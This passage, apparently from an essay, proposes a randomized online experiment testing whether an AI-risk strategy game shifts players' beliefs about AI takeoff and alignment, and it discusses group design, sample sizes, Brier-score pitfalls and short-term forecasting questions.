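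### A test for an AI game

Researchers could test a single-player game online with four groups. They would recruit paid participants and assign them at random:

| Group | What its members do |
|---|---|
| Easy game | Play five runs in which alignment is easy and a typical run has a 10% risk of disaster |
| Hard game | Play the same game with alignment secretly harder and a typical risk of 60% |
| Essay | Spend the same amount of time reading the game's facts and arguments |
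| Nothing | Only answer the questions |

Comparing the games with the essay would show whether playing adds anything to reading. Comparing the two games would show how much a number the designer chose affects what players believe about the world.

Everyone would answer questions about takeoff speed and alignment before and after. For example, if AI could replace all the researchers at a leading company, how likely is it that AI would surpass people at nearly everything within a year? How likely is it that the first such AI would pursue aims its developers didn't intend? Players would also estimate how many runs in 100 end in disaster in the version they played. The correct answer is known, so their estimates would show how well they had learned the game's odds.

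Suppose all groups start by giving a 25% chance that the first such AI would have unintended aims. Afterwards, the easy-game group gives 15% and the hard-game group gives 35%. Even without knowing the right probability, researchers could conclude that at least one version made its players less accurate, though nothing in the game would show which one. If the right probability is 25% or lower, the hard game moved players away from it, and if it is 25% or higher, the easy game did.

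If both groups instead moved by the same amount, the hidden risk probably didn't cause the change. The game's story or its arguments might have, and the essay group's answers would help show which.

An experiment with about 142 people per group, or 568 in all, would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of five percentage points between two groups. This estimate uses the online race experiment's assumptions about how much answers vary and correlate.

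The researchers could also use the study to test ways of telling players that they won by luck. They would show a random half of the winners how close they had come to disaster and tell the other half only that they had won. If the near-miss findings apply, the first half should take fewer risks in another run. The two groups' stated probabilities might hardly differ, so the researchers should record choices as well as estimates.

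### Questions that reality can answer

Questions about takeoff may not resolve for years, so the test also needs perhaps 30 questions that will resolve within six months. Half could be about people's decisions, such as whether a leading company will delay a model because of a safety test, or whether the United States and China will announce a new agreement on AI. The rest could be about technology, such as whether METR's next estimate of the speed-up at an AI company will exceed a given figure. If Green's results carry over to the players themselves, the game should help more with the questions about decisions.

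A better average score wouldn't be enough to show that players had learned something. Suppose they give each of 20 AI developments a 40% chance before playing and a 60% chance afterwards. If 12 of them happen, the average Brier score improves from 0.56 to 0.48, but only because the players raised all their forecasts and most of the developments happened. The players are no better than before at distinguishing the developments that will happen from those that won't.

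Researchers should check whether players give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. They should include some questions where expecting rapid progress leads to the right answer and some where it leads to the wrong one. They should also repeat the study over another half-year, because one surprising breakthrough could settle a dozen questions about AI in the same direction.

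The tournament gives some idea of how many people this part would need. In the first year, probability training improved accuracy by nearly half a standard deviation among people who answered more than 30 questions. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 75 people per group, and detecting one half as large would take about 300. A fifth group could take the 45-minute training instead of playing, to test whether an hour with a game improves accuracy as much as the training does.

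Six months later, everyone would answer the questions about takeoff and alignment again, along with new short-term questions. The researchers should pay people for finishing this survey and report how many dropped out of each group. They should also publish their planned analysis before the study starts, so that they can't pick the comparison that looks best afterwards.

In the meantime, participants could update their forecasts whenever they liked. A game might make its players follow AI news more closely and revise their estimates more often, which could make them better forecasters even if the game's own odds were wrong. If so, their advantage should be larger on the new questions than on those they answered on the day they played.
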